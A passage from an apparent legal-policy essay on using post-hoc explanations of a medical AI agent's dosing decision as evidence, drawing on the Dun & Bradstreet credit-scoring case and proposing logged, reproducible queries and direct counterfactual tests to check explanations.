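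She might also sue under national law for compensation for her lost fingers, but she would first need some idea of what had gone wrong. The Austrian social ministry writes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. The hospital, the supplier and possibly a regulator would all have better access to that explanation than she would.

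### Explanations as evidence

Even if the patient gets an explanation, the people who produce it may have an interest in what it shows. Suppose the agent would not have changed the dose if her blood pressure had been 64 instead of 58, or if she had received another litre of fluid that evening. Both explanations are true, but the hospital would prefer to show her the first, which points to her illness, while the supplier might prefer the second, which points to the hospital's care.

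Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The methods leave many choices open, and there is usually no agreed way to tell which result is correct. The nearest-patient search has this weakness, since rescaling two measurements changed its answer. A supplier could try 20 settings and report only the most flattering result.

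In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the company gave the woman an explanation that was easy to understand but apparently did not describe the decision. It told her that certain data about her had been "given equal weighting". The information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal of a €10 contract. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts.

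An expert appointed by that court proposed a way to check the explanation. The company would disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against them. The EU Court did not adopt this list as the required explanation, and a formula alone would not be clear enough to meet its standard. The list is still a good one for an expert verifying an explanation, who needs far more detail than the person reading it.

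Logged, reproducible queries allow a similar check on a learned agent. Besides the records needed to reconstruct the decision, the hospital would have to store the exact query and the version and settings of the explanation program. Months later, an expert for the patient could rerun the query, confirm that it gives the same answer, and then vary the settings. If one reasonable scaling attributes the decision to blood pressure and another attributes it to the missing fluid, a court should give little weight to either explanation.

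She could also bypass the explanation program and test the agent directly. If the hospital claims that a blood pressure of 64 would have prevented the higher dose, she enters 64, leaves the other inputs unchanged and sees what the agent recommends. This test takes seconds and works no matter who chose the counterfactual. But it requires the exact version of the agent that recommended the dose, which the supplier may have replaced several times since. Under the procedure for trade secrets, a court could examine the agent without making it public.

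This is a good reply to the objection that a supplier can invent a convenient explanation after an accident. It works less well if the supplier chose a convenient explanation method before selling the product, because every logged answer would then be both reproducible and flattering. A reproducible answer can also be wrong, since a surrogate that tests the wrong measurement will do so each time the query is repeated. An investigator would therefore do better to use the explanation as a source of claims to test on the agent than as proof of why the agent recommended the dose.

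Logs can also expose the doctor to unfair blame. A log might record that she opened the explanation for four seconds before doubling the dose, which could look like negligence to a court. But four seconds may have been enough to read a rule with two conditions, and she may have spent the previous ten minutes examining the patient. Equally detailed records of how the developers chose the reward and tested the agent would help a court judge her share of the responsibility fairly.
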